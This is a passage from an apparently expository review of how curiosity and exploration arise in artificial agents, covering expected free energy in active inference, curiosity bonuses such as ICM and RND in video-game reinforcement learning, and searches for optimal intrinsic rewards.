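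The agent's preferences can also outweigh the information-seeking term. If lamp B always shows green and the agent's preferences put 80% on green, G is 0.32 bits for lamp B and 1.32 − 0.53 = 0.79 bits for lamp A, so the agent looks at lamp B and learns nothing. With these lamps, the agent switches to lamp B when its preference for green passes about 68%. An agent that minimises expected free energy can still choose a dark room if it prefers darkness strongly enough.

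### Where the information-seeking term comes from

Friston and his colleagues justify expected free energy, G, by arguing that everything in a living system minimises free energy, including whatever selects its plans. They conclude that the only consistent belief an agent can hold about its own plans is that those plans will minimise free energy in the future. Millidge and colleagues point out that this argument requires a definition of free energy in the future, and that G is not the obvious one.

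They construct a more natural candidate by taking the original formula and averaging it over predicted observations. They call the result the free energy of the future:

Free energy of the future = E[log₂ Q(x|o) − log₂ p̃(o,x)]

Expected free energy = E[log₂ Q(x|π) − log₂ p̃(o,x)]

Here p̃(o,x) is the agent's model of observations and states, biased towards what it prefers. The two formulas differ only in which of the agent's beliefs they compare with this model. The free energy of the future uses the belief *after* an observation, Q(x|o), as ordinary free energy does, while expected free energy uses the belief *before* the observation, Q(x|π). Subtracting expected free energy from the free energy of the future leaves E[log₂ Q(x|o) − log₂ Q(x|π)], the expected information gain, so expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus the information gain. The information-seeking term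 comes from using the earlier belief, not from extending free energy into the future.

Millidge and colleagues argue that the natural extension of free energy to future outcomes discourages exploration. This quantity, the free energy of the future, splits into two terms, one of which is information gain with a plus sign. An agent that minimises the total would therefore pursue its goals while exploring as little as possible. In ordinary perception, the same term is useful because it keeps the agent from changing its beliefs more than the evidence requires.

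This conclusion is too strong for an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly. Lamp A's information gain adds 0.53 bits to the total, but the other term is 0.53 bits lower than for lamp B, because lamp A's colour is easier to predict once the prize's location is known. Both lamps therefore total 1 bit, and the agent is indifferent between them. An appendix to the paper shows that, in general, the free energy of the future reduces to the goal-seeking term alone when beliefs are exact.

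A limit on computation can make an agent less curious by making its inference imperfect. An agent that could not revise its beliefs at all would expect 1.74 bits from lamp A and 1 bit from lamp B, so it would avoid the informative lamp.

As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose that agents minimise the divergence between the future they predict and the future they prefer. Information gain again appears in this formula with a minus sign. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) generalise the idea in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, arguing that maximising the evidence for preferred outcomes produces reward-seeking, while minimising the divergence from a preferred future produces both reward-seeking and information-seeking.

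With the two lamps, however, the agent predicts red and green equally often from either lamp and prefers them equally, so the divergence is zero for both and does not favour the informative one. As before, the other term cancels the information gain. An agent with exact beliefs that minimises this divergence tries to make its observations as varied as its preferences, and noise can provide that variety as well as information can. The table gives the totals in bits when the agent has no preference between colours.

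| Quantity the agent minimises | Lamp A (informative) | Lamp B (random) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future, exact beliefs | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Free energy of the future, beliefs that never change | 1.74 | 1 | B |
| Expected free energy | 0.47 | 1 | A |
| Divergence from the preferred future | 0 | 0 | Either |

Millidge and colleagues do not object to expected free energy as a practical tool, since seeking information can help an agent in the long run. Their analysis covers agents that treat time steps separately. They suspect that an agent that plans over connected steps and models its own future learning could explore well by pursuing its goals. The gambler at the slot machines is one such agent. They also leave open whether a continuous-time version of the theory could justify the information-seeking term.

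### Replies from active-inference researchers

Some replies take up that last possibility. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* showed that expected free energy usually lies below the expected surprise, so minimising it does not force surprise down. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) grants that expected free energy "is not a bound on surprisal" and bases it on the paths that a system is most likely to take through its possible states, much as physicists derive a planet's orbit from a principle of least action. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach and applies it to different kinds of systems, only some of which can be described as inferring their own actions. An argument of this form may explain why certain systems look curious, but it does not show that an agent trained to predict will become one of them.

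Another reply treats expected free energy as a belief that the agent starts with. Kiefer accepts that expected free energy uses the agent's belief before an observation, whereas ordinary free energy uses the belief after it. He argues that this suits its role of predicting which plans the agent will probably follow. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) likewise obtain planning by giving the agent a prior belief that it will follow plans with low expected free energy. The agent then acts as it expects to, and its preference for information is part of that prior.

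They also write that "one cannot learn to be curious", because the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes. The same situation therefore calls for different actions at different times, which no fixed rule from observations to actions can capture. This argument holds for a policy that sees only the current observation. But a policy with memory can keep track of what it has learned, so the argument does not show that training could never produce exploration.

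In 2026, Nuijten and colleagues in Eindhoven recovered expected free energy without changing the formula for free energy. They added "epistemic priors" that raise the probability of informative observations to the agent's model. Minimising ordinary free energy on this enlarged model yields expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. They say they constructed the priors to produce this result.

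In a small maze, one of two arms held a reward, and a cue in a side branch showed which one. Over 200 episodes, agents with the priors visited the cue every time and always found the reward. Two kinds of agent without the priors never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of episodes. In a larger task, where an agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the priors brought no benefit. Agents succeeded in 89% of episodes both with the priors and with only a correction for planning. Those without the priors were also slightly faster, averaging 27 steps against 31. Agents saw the key and door as they moved around, so they didn't need to make a detour for information.

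The maze results show that the priors are sufficient for seeking information. Nuijten and colleagues also call them necessary, but that is true only for planners like theirs. The agents without priors made plans that could depend on their location but not on what the cue would show. A planner that could plan its response to the cue would visit it for the reward alone, because one extra step raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%. The priors make up for a limit on planning, as the imaginary tenth of a coin did for the short-sighted gambler.

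*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group, proves that free energy on the enlarged model equals free energy on the original model plus several entropy terms. It attributes everything specific to active inference to those added terms. Without them, an agent that minimises free energy only infers which futures fit its preferences. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (October 2026) extends the method to agents that are still learning how their world works, again by adding epistemic priors to the model.

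*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) drops the connection to preferences and builds an intrinsic motivation for RL agents from only the novelty term of expected free energy. Used this way, the term is a hand-built bonus for information gain.

An agent that seeks low surprise can therefore be curious or indifferent, depending on which quantity about the future it minimises. With exact beliefs, an agent can predict both lamps equally well under any objective in the table, but only expected free energy sends it to the informative one. In these models the designer chooses that objective, through the formula or the priors, and it does not follow from predicting well.

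## Hand-built curiosity rewards in video games

Schmidhuber tested his early curious agents in a world with 100 states. By 2017, researchers were adding curiosity rewards to agents that saw only a video game's screen. The results are the main evidence that hand-built rewards of this kind work.

Many video games suit this research because they rarely award points. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari 2600 platform game, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even in perfect play. An agent that learns only from the score learns nothing until it reaches a reward, and random actions seldom reach one. A curiosity bonus gives the agent something to learn from before then.

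### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

One obvious curiosity bonus is the agent's error in predicting each pixel of the next picture. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, explain that leaves moving in a breeze would hold such an agent's attention, as any noise would, even though the leaves don't affect it. The researchers wanted the agent to predict only what it can control or what can affect it.

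Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) computes the reward in three steps:

1. A network reduces each picture s to a short list of numbers, its features φ(s). An "inverse model" receives the features of two successive pictures and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts the features to improve this guess, so they have no reason to record the leaves.
2. A "forward model" receives the current features and the action aₜ, and predicts the features of the next picture. The prediction is φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
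3. The reward is the squared error of that prediction, multiplied by a constant η that sets its scale:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The inverse model is good at picking out what the agent controls, but less good at picking out things that affect the agent and that it doesn't control, such as an approaching enemy, because the learned features include these only if they help identify the agent's action.

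Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze built on the shooter game *Doom*, where the only reward from the game was one point for finding a vest. When agents started 270 steps from the vest, a standard RL agent that explored at random never learned the task, while the curious agent learned it perfectly. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs, and an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels never succeeded. When the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so the benefit depended on what the bonus measured.

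They then trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. An agent that always falls in never sees the other side, so it never gets a curiosity reward for crossing. On the third level, extra training made the agent worse. It was stuck at a hard spot and could already predict everything up to that point, so its curiosity reward fell almost to zero and its policy deteriorated.

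### Fifty-four environments without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* in which curious agents controlled both paddles, two simulated robots and two 3D mazes. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents. They also hid the end of each game from the learning algorithm, because knowing when a game ends can reveal the goal. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent rewarded just for staying alive scores well.

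The study compared several kinds of features. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Curious agents outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games with features from an inverse model, and in 70% with features from a network that kept its random starting parameters. The random features did well partly because they never changed, which gave the forward model a steady target. But learned features carried over better to new levels of *Super Mario Bros.*

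In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents failed to beat even a random agent. Elsewhere they learned a good deal. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the Mario agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant learned something like walking, and a robot with a paddle learned to keep balls in the air. The two curious *Pong* players held rallies so long that they broke the program that ran the game. Against the ordinary computer opponent, the agent's games kept getting longer after its score had levelled off, because it was learning to get more bounces rather than more points.

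Part of this success comes from how the games are designed. When a player dies, the game usually returns to its opening scenes, which the agent has seen many times and predicts well. Dying therefore reduces the agent's curiosity reward, so the agent learns to survive. If death led somewhere new, the same bonus could teach it to die. In *Breakout*, each broken brick makes the pattern on the screen less familiar, while losing the last life restores the familiar wall, so the agent collects points as a by-product of looking for new patterns. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out levels to lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and score often coincide.

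### Random Network Distillation and *Montezuma's Revenge*

Later in 2018 a largely overlapping team, Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, set out four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

- The model has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The model lacks necessary information or is too simple for the task.
- Training has failed to find the best version of the model.

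Prediction error is a sign of novelty only when it comes from a shortage of examples. Random Network Distillation (RND) therefore gives the agent a prediction problem that has no randomness and that its model is large enough to solve.

The method uses two networks. The target network f has random parameters that never change, and it turns any picture x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ trains on the pictures the agent has seen, learning to produce the same numbers. The bonus is the predictor's error on the new picture:

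i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary, but the same picture always produces the same ones, so the predictor can learn them for familiar pictures and will tend to be wrong about unfamiliar ones. In a test with handwritten digits, the predictor's error on new examples of a digit fell steadily as it trained on more examples of that digit.

RND works only because the predictor is imperfect. A learner powerful enough to reconstruct the target network from its outputs would match it on every picture, including ones it had never seen, so the bonus would vanish everywhere. Ordinary training does not reconstruct the target that well. As in Schmidhuber's theory, limited computation makes the signal informative, but a designer still has to turn the signal into a reward.

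The algorithm counts curiosity rewards from later games, because otherwise the risk of dying would deter the agent from a dangerous jump towards a secret room. It counts points only until the current game ends, because an agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die and repeat if points from later games counted too. The algorithm estimates future curiosity rewards and future score separately and adds the two. It also rescales the curiosity bonus continually, because the size of the prediction error varies between games and shrinks during training.

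The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms. These are the average scores that Burda and colleagues report, with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, as the learner in their own three agents:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO with a bonus for error in predicting the next picture's features | 400 |
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Best earlier method | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
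| PPO with RND | 8,152 |

Random network distillation (RND) was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Training took about 2 billion frames of play. The best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one longer run visited all 24 and completed the level once. One RND agent found 21 rooms even without learning from the game's score.

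Results were mixed on five other hard Atari games. RND raised the score from 0 to 1,859 on *Venture* and from 105 to 8,666 on *Private Eye*, where an earlier method had reached 15,806. It made little difference on *Gravitar*, *Solaris* and *Pitfall!*. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021) examines how much such bonuses help across the whole Atari collection.

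The RND agent also had trouble with long plans. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key opens only one door. To get through the final two doors, the agent must pass up doors that are easier to reach and give an immediate reward. It rarely did so, because the bonus for saving a key was too small and came too late.

Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often started doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect that the bonus for such moments stayed high because they are hard to reach alive and so remained rare in the agent's experience. This looks like a curiosity drive in the full sense, since the agent pursued unfamiliar situations that brought it no points.

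### The noisy TV

The agent that scored 400 in the table settled into moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had made the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one, to keep agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. At the boundary between the rooms, the agent therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it across. The two rooms look different, so its prediction error there stayed high however long it practised.

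This is a natural case of the noisy TV problem, which the large-scale study had already tested. Burda and colleagues built a 3D maze of nine rooms and started the agent in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it received one point for reaching the goal. It never got there without a bonus, but with a prediction-error bonus it typically learned to get there every time.

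They then put a television on a wall and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The agent could not predict the next picture, so it could collect curiosity reward by changing channels without exploring the maze. It learned drastically more slowly with both random and inverse-model features, though in long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

ICM passed a similar-looking test in 2017. Pathak and colleagues covered 40% of the picture with white noise, and the agent still found the vest every time. But the agent had no influence over that noise, so the inverse model could leave it out of the features. When the agent holds the remote control, a new picture on the screen reveals which action the agent just took, so the features keep some information about the picture.

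Patterns that are very hard to learn can also trap an agent, as Schmidhuber noted in 1991. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey the laws of physics, but predicting where each one will land is so hard that the robot could keep playing with them and ignore everything else. An object that an agent with unlimited computation could predict can therefore act as a noisy TV for a limited one.

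### Rewarding what can be learned

In principle, a reward for information gain solves the problem, just as it steered the active-inference agent towards the informative lamp. But the agent has to track how probable every version of its model is, which takes a lot of computation when the observations are pictures. VIME, a method from 2016, approximates this reward. In the *Doom* maze, agents using VIME reached the vest in 46% of attempts on average, against 100% for agents using ICM. The two used different RL algorithms, and VIME's algorithm reached the vest in only 26% of attempts without a bonus, so the comparison does not show which bonus is better.

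Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta proposed a substitute that takes less computation. They train five forward models, each with different starting parameters and a different random sample of the agent's experience, and reward the agent for the variance of their predictions. Suppose a spot on the television is black (0) or white (1) at random. Early on, the models might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, a variance of 0.04. With more data they all approach the average, say 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and the variance drops to 0.0002. The squared error of a model that predicts 0.5 stays at 0.25 however much data it sees. In the maze with the television, agents with this bonus did better than agents with a prediction-error bonus. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

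An agent can measure how much its models' predictions differ for an action before taking it, so it can compute the reward without waiting for the outcome. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) used this property to train an exploration policy inside a learned model of the world. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used it to train a real robot arm without RL, by adjusting the policy directly towards actions for which the predictions differed. On objects it had not seen before, the arm made contact in about 67% of its actions, against 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained by RL on prediction error. Because the training method changed along with the bonus, the experiment doesn't show how much the bonus contributed.

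Schmidhuber's own remedy from 1991, rewarding learning progress, took longer to reach games. The ICM paper said in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, returned to a design much like his, with a second network that learns to predict errors:

r = (predicted log error of the previous model) − (log error of the current model)

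The reward for watching noise averages about zero, as in Schmidhuber's version. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Their theorem only sets an upper limit on the gain for a given reward, so a large reward could still accompany a small gain, even though they describe the reward as rising with information gain.

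Researchers compared several curiosity bonuses in *Mountain Car*, a simple driving task, and measured how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent visited. In a noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with inverse-model features, as in ICM | 90.9% | 12.8% |
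| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Noise hurt the learning-progress agent least, but without noise it explored less than two of the others. With noise, its lead over the disagreement agent was small compared with the variation between runs. RND did worse with noise even though its target network is deterministic, probably because random observations can stay unfamiliar for a long time. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the learning-progress agent began to earn meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while RND needed at least 40 million.

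### A bonus for unpredictable futures

A more recent bonus looks further ahead than the next picture. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, train one network to represent the agent's current state and action, φ(s,a), and another to represent a state that it reached later in the same run, ψ(s_f). Training is contrastive, which means that it moves true pairs of present and future closer together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The reward is the distance that remains between the two:

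r = ‖φ(s,a) − ψ(s_f)‖

The reward is large when the agent ends up somewhere that seemed unlikely given where it had been. If the networks captured the probabilities perfectly, the reward would be highest for actions that could lead to many different states, provided the agent had visited those states before. Random flicker does not help the networks match a current state with a future one, so training does not push them to represent it. The agent still visited every cell of a large grid with a flickering region, but Mohamed and colleagues did not test any other bonus there.

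Without any task reward, their agents unlocked more achievements than ICM and RND agents in Craftax, a survival game that resembles a two-dimensional *Minecraft*. Their simulated humanoid also learned to escape from a U-shaped maze by jumping over the wall, which agents with the other bonuses never did. The agents received joint angles or lists of nearby objects as input, so these results don't show whether the method works on images. The method also needed some tuning by hand, because the best way to measure distance was different for the robots and for Craftax.

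Unlike ICM and RND rewards, this bonus does not fade as an environment becomes familiar. In a toy world shaped like a branching tree, the agent settled at a fork from which it could still reach several different places. It would have had the same incentive to stay there even with perfect knowledge of the tree. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for keeping its options open at least as much as for learning, although Mohamed and colleagues present it as a form of curiosity.

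### What the bonuses show about emergence

The walking, juggling and long rallies emerged from the bonus, the learning algorithm and the environment together, without anyone programming them. But in every case a designer built in the drive behind them by choosing what to predict and writing the error, disagreement or progress into the reward.

The experiments also do not show that agents need such a bonus. PPO scored about 2,500 on *Montezuma's Revenge* without one, and even a random agent leaves the first room once every few million steps. The agents that failed completely without a bonus, as in the mazes, had started from scratch on a single task and explored mostly by chance. Their failure is weak evidence about an agent that has practised on many related tasks and could have learned how to search.

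Success in games also doesn't show that animals explore in the same way. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* trained agents in a simulated fruit fly's body with 20 different intrinsic rewards, including ICM, RND, disagreement and Mohamed and colleagues' bonus, and compared them with recordings of real flies walking in the dark. The agents that best matched the flies' turning and brain activity overall were rewarded for acquiring a varied set of behaviours that are easy to tell apart, rather than for prediction error or learning progress.

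In ICM and RND, as in Schmidhuber's system, one part predicts and another chooses the actions, and the predictions influence the actions only through the bonus. These systems therefore don't test whether better prediction can itself produce exploration. A test would need an agent that uses its predictive model to choose its actions and gets no reward for novelty or learning.

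## Searching for the best reward for a limited agent

In the video-game experiments, people wrote the curiosity rewards. An outer search can instead find them by trying different reward functions and keeping whichever serves the real task best. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that animals have no designer to define a reward for them, so evolution presumably did something similar. If a search that selects only for task success keeps choosing rewards for exploration, nobody has to assume in advance that curiosity is useful. But a search can choose only from the options its designer provides, and in several of the search experiments those options included a reward for novelty.

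### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the search as an optimisation problem, which they first proposed in 2009:

r* = the reward function r in R that maximises E[F(h)], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm and all its limits, and A(r) is that agent when it learns from the reward function r.
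- R is the set of reward functions that the search may try.
- P is a probability distribution over environments, and M is one environment drawn from it.
- h is the history of everything the agent observes and does during its life in M.
- F(h) is the fitness of that life, meaning the designer's score for it, and E is the average over environments and lives.

The agent learns only from the reward r, never from the fitness F. The set of candidate rewards R includes one that equals the fitness the agent gains as it gains it, so the best reward in R must yield at least as much fitness as that one. It yields more only if this particular agent gains more fitness by pursuing something other than fitness.

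### Playing with empty boxes

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, the agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of its four corners. When the agent opens a box with food in it, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. The open box then has a 10% chance of closing at each step, and new food appears once it has closed. Fitness is the number of meals. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation, and it sometimes acts at random. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning a value to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

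In one version, the boxes supplied food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. In both versions, the best reward function led to more meals than the best one that rewarded only eating. In the second version, the best function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for a hungry step with a box half open, and −0.05 for any other hungry step. Opening a box therefore gave 0.04 more reward than any other hungry step, whether or not there was food inside. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, so it had already learned how to reach the food when it appeared.

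This drive emerged from the search, but it is closer to play than to curiosity. The inputs to the reward functions did not include what the agent had seen or learned before, so none of them could give extra reward for new things, and the agent received the same reward for opening a box the thousandth time as the first.

Even the best reward based only on eating produced some exploration. It gave a small negative reward for every hungry step, which made the agent's starting estimates, all close to zero, optimistic. Designers sometimes use optimistic starting estimates on purpose to encourage exploration, and here they resulted from the search.

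Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree. Eating contributes to fitness almost directly and playing with boxes much later, but a search can favour rewarding either because both contribute. They also point out that the advantage of rewarding play depends on the agent's limits. A reward for eating would be enough if the agent had a long enough life, an unchanging world and an algorithm that eventually finds the best behaviour.

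### How the benefit depends on planning depth

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, directly varied one such limit, the number of steps ahead an agent can plan. Their agent lives in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The agent can see the worm, learns where its own actions lead, and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. It may need to plan up to 8 steps ahead to reach the worm and eat it. If the worm is farther away than the agent can plan, every action looks equally good and the agent picks one at random.

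The search could combine two rewards:

r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after one step earns nothing from the second part, repeating it after two steps earns half of β₂, and repeating it after ten steps earns 90% of β₂. If β₂ is positive, the agent is drawn to actions it hasn't taken recently.

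Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the agent doesn't plan, so no reward can influence it. From depth 8 onwards the agent can always find the worm by planning, and no inner reward improves on the reward for eating. At the depths in between, the best inner reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

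They conjecture that the same holds for other limits, so that an unbounded agent never gains from an inner reward that differs from the objective. They define an unbounded agent as one that can follow any rule that maps histories to actions, including the best one, so it is hard to see how another reward could help it.

In a second version of the experiment, the agent could plan as far ahead as it liked but saw the worm only when it was standing on it. It also had no memory of which corridors it had already checked. Singh and colleagues report how many worms it ate in a life of 10,000 steps:

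| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (actions not taken recently) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so actions are random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found by the search | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating got stuck and did worse than chance because its model predicted that worms would reappear where it had eaten before. The best reward put most of its weight on actions the agent had not taken recently, so the agent went through the corridors systematically. Sorg and colleagues found that in longer runs, the agent with this reward ate a worm about every 13 steps, compared with every 9 steps for a planner that kept track of where the worm could be.

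Part of this gain comes from memory. The planner could not remember where it had looked, but the reward depended on how long ago the agent had taken each action, which supplied some of the missing information. The drive did little to improve learning, since the agent's model stayed wrong about where worms appear. Limited computation made a drive to explore useful in this experiment, but the search did not invent the drive. Sorg and colleagues had put it on a short list of options because they expected it to produce systematic exploration.

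### A dark room worth avoiding

Limits can also favour a reward for avoiding the unknown. Another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments has a dark room in the middle of the grid (unrelated to the dark-room problem in active inference). The agent's location sensor gives the same reading in both of the room's squares, so the agent cannot learn an accurate model of how to cross from one side to the other. An agent rewarded only for eating kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted some chance of coming out on the other side.

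This time the search could combine rewards for eating, for places where the agent's model was wrong, and for actions it had rarely tried. Errors in opposite directions cancelled in the measure of model error, so ordinary randomness added little to it. The best weights were 0.267 for eating, −0.963 for model error and 0.047 for rarely tried actions. The agent explored slightly as it built its model, then took the long way round the dark room. It ate about six and a half times as much as the agent rewarded only for eating, and almost as much as the best possible agent that avoids the room.

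The search selected the opposite of a prediction-error bonus, which made sense because no amount of practice would have allowed this agent's model to describe the room. A limited model therefore does not always make an agent more curious. Here, the limit made it worthwhile to avoid what the agent could not predict. The same weights also worked well in a second world, where a fan blew the agent away from its food.

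### Which reward suits which environment

If the best reward depends on the environment and the score, the results of a search in one environment may not hold in another. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2024; later published in the journal *Open Mind*) tested this in simulation with six existing intrinsic rewards. Agents explored mazes of 100 places for 2,000 steps, and the study scored them on three goals: discovering every place, learning an accurate model of the maze, and visiting all places equally often.

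Across 135 kinds of maze, information gain was the best reward on average for discovering places and for learning the model. Novelty, a reward for reaching rarely visited places, was best for spreading visits evenly. But the ranking changed with the maze:

- In some mazes, 50 extra one-way routes led into a single room. Novelty was best at discovering places here, because agents that sought information kept testing untried actions, and many of those sent them back to that room.
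- In others, one room had 50 extra routes leading out of it. Learning the model meant returning to that room many times, which novelty discourages, so information gain did better.
- In mazes with a room where actions had partly random results, agents rewarded for surprise tended to stay in that room, much as agents stay with a noisy TV.
- In a maze laid out as a line, novelty was among the best rewards for discovering places. When the maze branched a lot, it was among the worst, because agents that headed for new places often left other branches untried.

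Empowerment, which rewards an agent for being where it has many options with predictable results, did badly everywhere. Unexplored places look unpredictable to such an agent, so it stayed where it had already been. An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best result for all three goals in every kind of maze, and also did very well at collecting extrinsic reward. A search that could weight the two might therefore find a fairly general reward, although people had already invented both components.

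These agents had to learn while they explored, so a reward could fail because the agent pursued it badly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that some rewards fail even when an agent maximises them perfectly. In its example, a machine has a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes blank, or it can keep the display running and never find out. The display shows random digits and colours that follow a known rule, so the agent can learn nothing from it.

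An agent that keeps the display can still hear the alarm, but however long the alarm stays silent, the agent can't be certain that it will never ring. Viteri and colleagues show that common versions of novelty, surprise and empowerment nevertheless reward choosing the display, because its pictures are varied, unpredictable or responsive to the agent's buttons. Some versions of information gain can also lead an agent to gather less evidence than it could. Using total information gain, with no discount for delay, avoids this problem if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent assigns each a nonzero probability.

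### Searching through programs

Trying every reward function becomes infeasible as the number of options grows. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) instead adjusted the reward in small steps during the agent's life. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* used a genetic algorithm to search for reward functions that helped agents learn.

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) gave their search far more options. They suspect that curiosity evolved because it exposes young animals to experiences that help them later. They searched for small programs that compute an intrinsic reward, each with up to 7 operations drawn from building blocks such as neural networks, memory buffers and measures of prediction error. After they removed duplicates and programs that could not work, about 52,000 remained. They tested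 26,000 of these, mostly ones whose operations resembled those of the best programs so far. The search took about 10 hours on 32 graphics processors, equivalent to 13 days on one.

Most programs did badly, and only about 0.5% were clearly better than the rest. The best one, which the researchers named FAST, uses only five operations. It trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the situation the agent has just reached. The reward for each step is high when the network's predictions for the situations before and after the step differ a lot. Of the top 16 programs, 13 were variants of FAST. The other three used a more complicated design that the researchers found hard to understand. As far as they know, nobody had proposed either design before.

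The search used only a simple grid world with picture observations, but the programs carried over to quite different tasks. Among those that did clearly well in the grid world, more than 90% also did well at landing a simulated spacecraft and at swinging up a two-link arm. Alet and colleagues then tried the best 16 on two simulated robots, a four-legged "ant" and a one-legged "hopper". The table gives the average reward per episode, as a range of one standard deviation around the mean:

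| Source of the intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random numbers | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Best 16 programs from the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Three published methods (ICM, RND and disagreement) | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The search therefore produced curiosity rewards about as good as the ones people had designed. This result is weaker evidence that curiosity emerges, because the score in the grid world was the number of different squares the agent visited, so the designers had already decided that the agent should explore. Their building blocks could also express ICM, RND and disagreement, but the programs they considered did not include rewards for learning progress, so the search could not have rediscovered Schmidhuber's theory.

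Another part of the study did use task reward. Alet and colleagues searched 2,500 formulas for combining the intrinsic reward i with the task reward r, and scored them on the spacecraft landing. At time t in a life of length T, the best formula gave the agent

[(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i)

At the start of life (t = 0) this equals i, so the agent pursues only curiosity. As t approaches T, the task reward dominates if i is small, which it usually was. The search could have produced a formula that ignored curiosity, but it found one that rewards curiosity early and shifts toward the task later. However, this result comes from one task, and the formulas received a ready-made curiosity reward as an input.

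### Searches from 2026

More recent searches have also relied on parts designed by people. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gave agents four "needs" that they could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door. For each need, the search set how much it mattered, how far one event satisfied it and how fast it returned, for a total of 12 numbers. The search used 1,560 training runs on two tasks with keys and doors, and Metoyer then tested the result on a third task with more doors.

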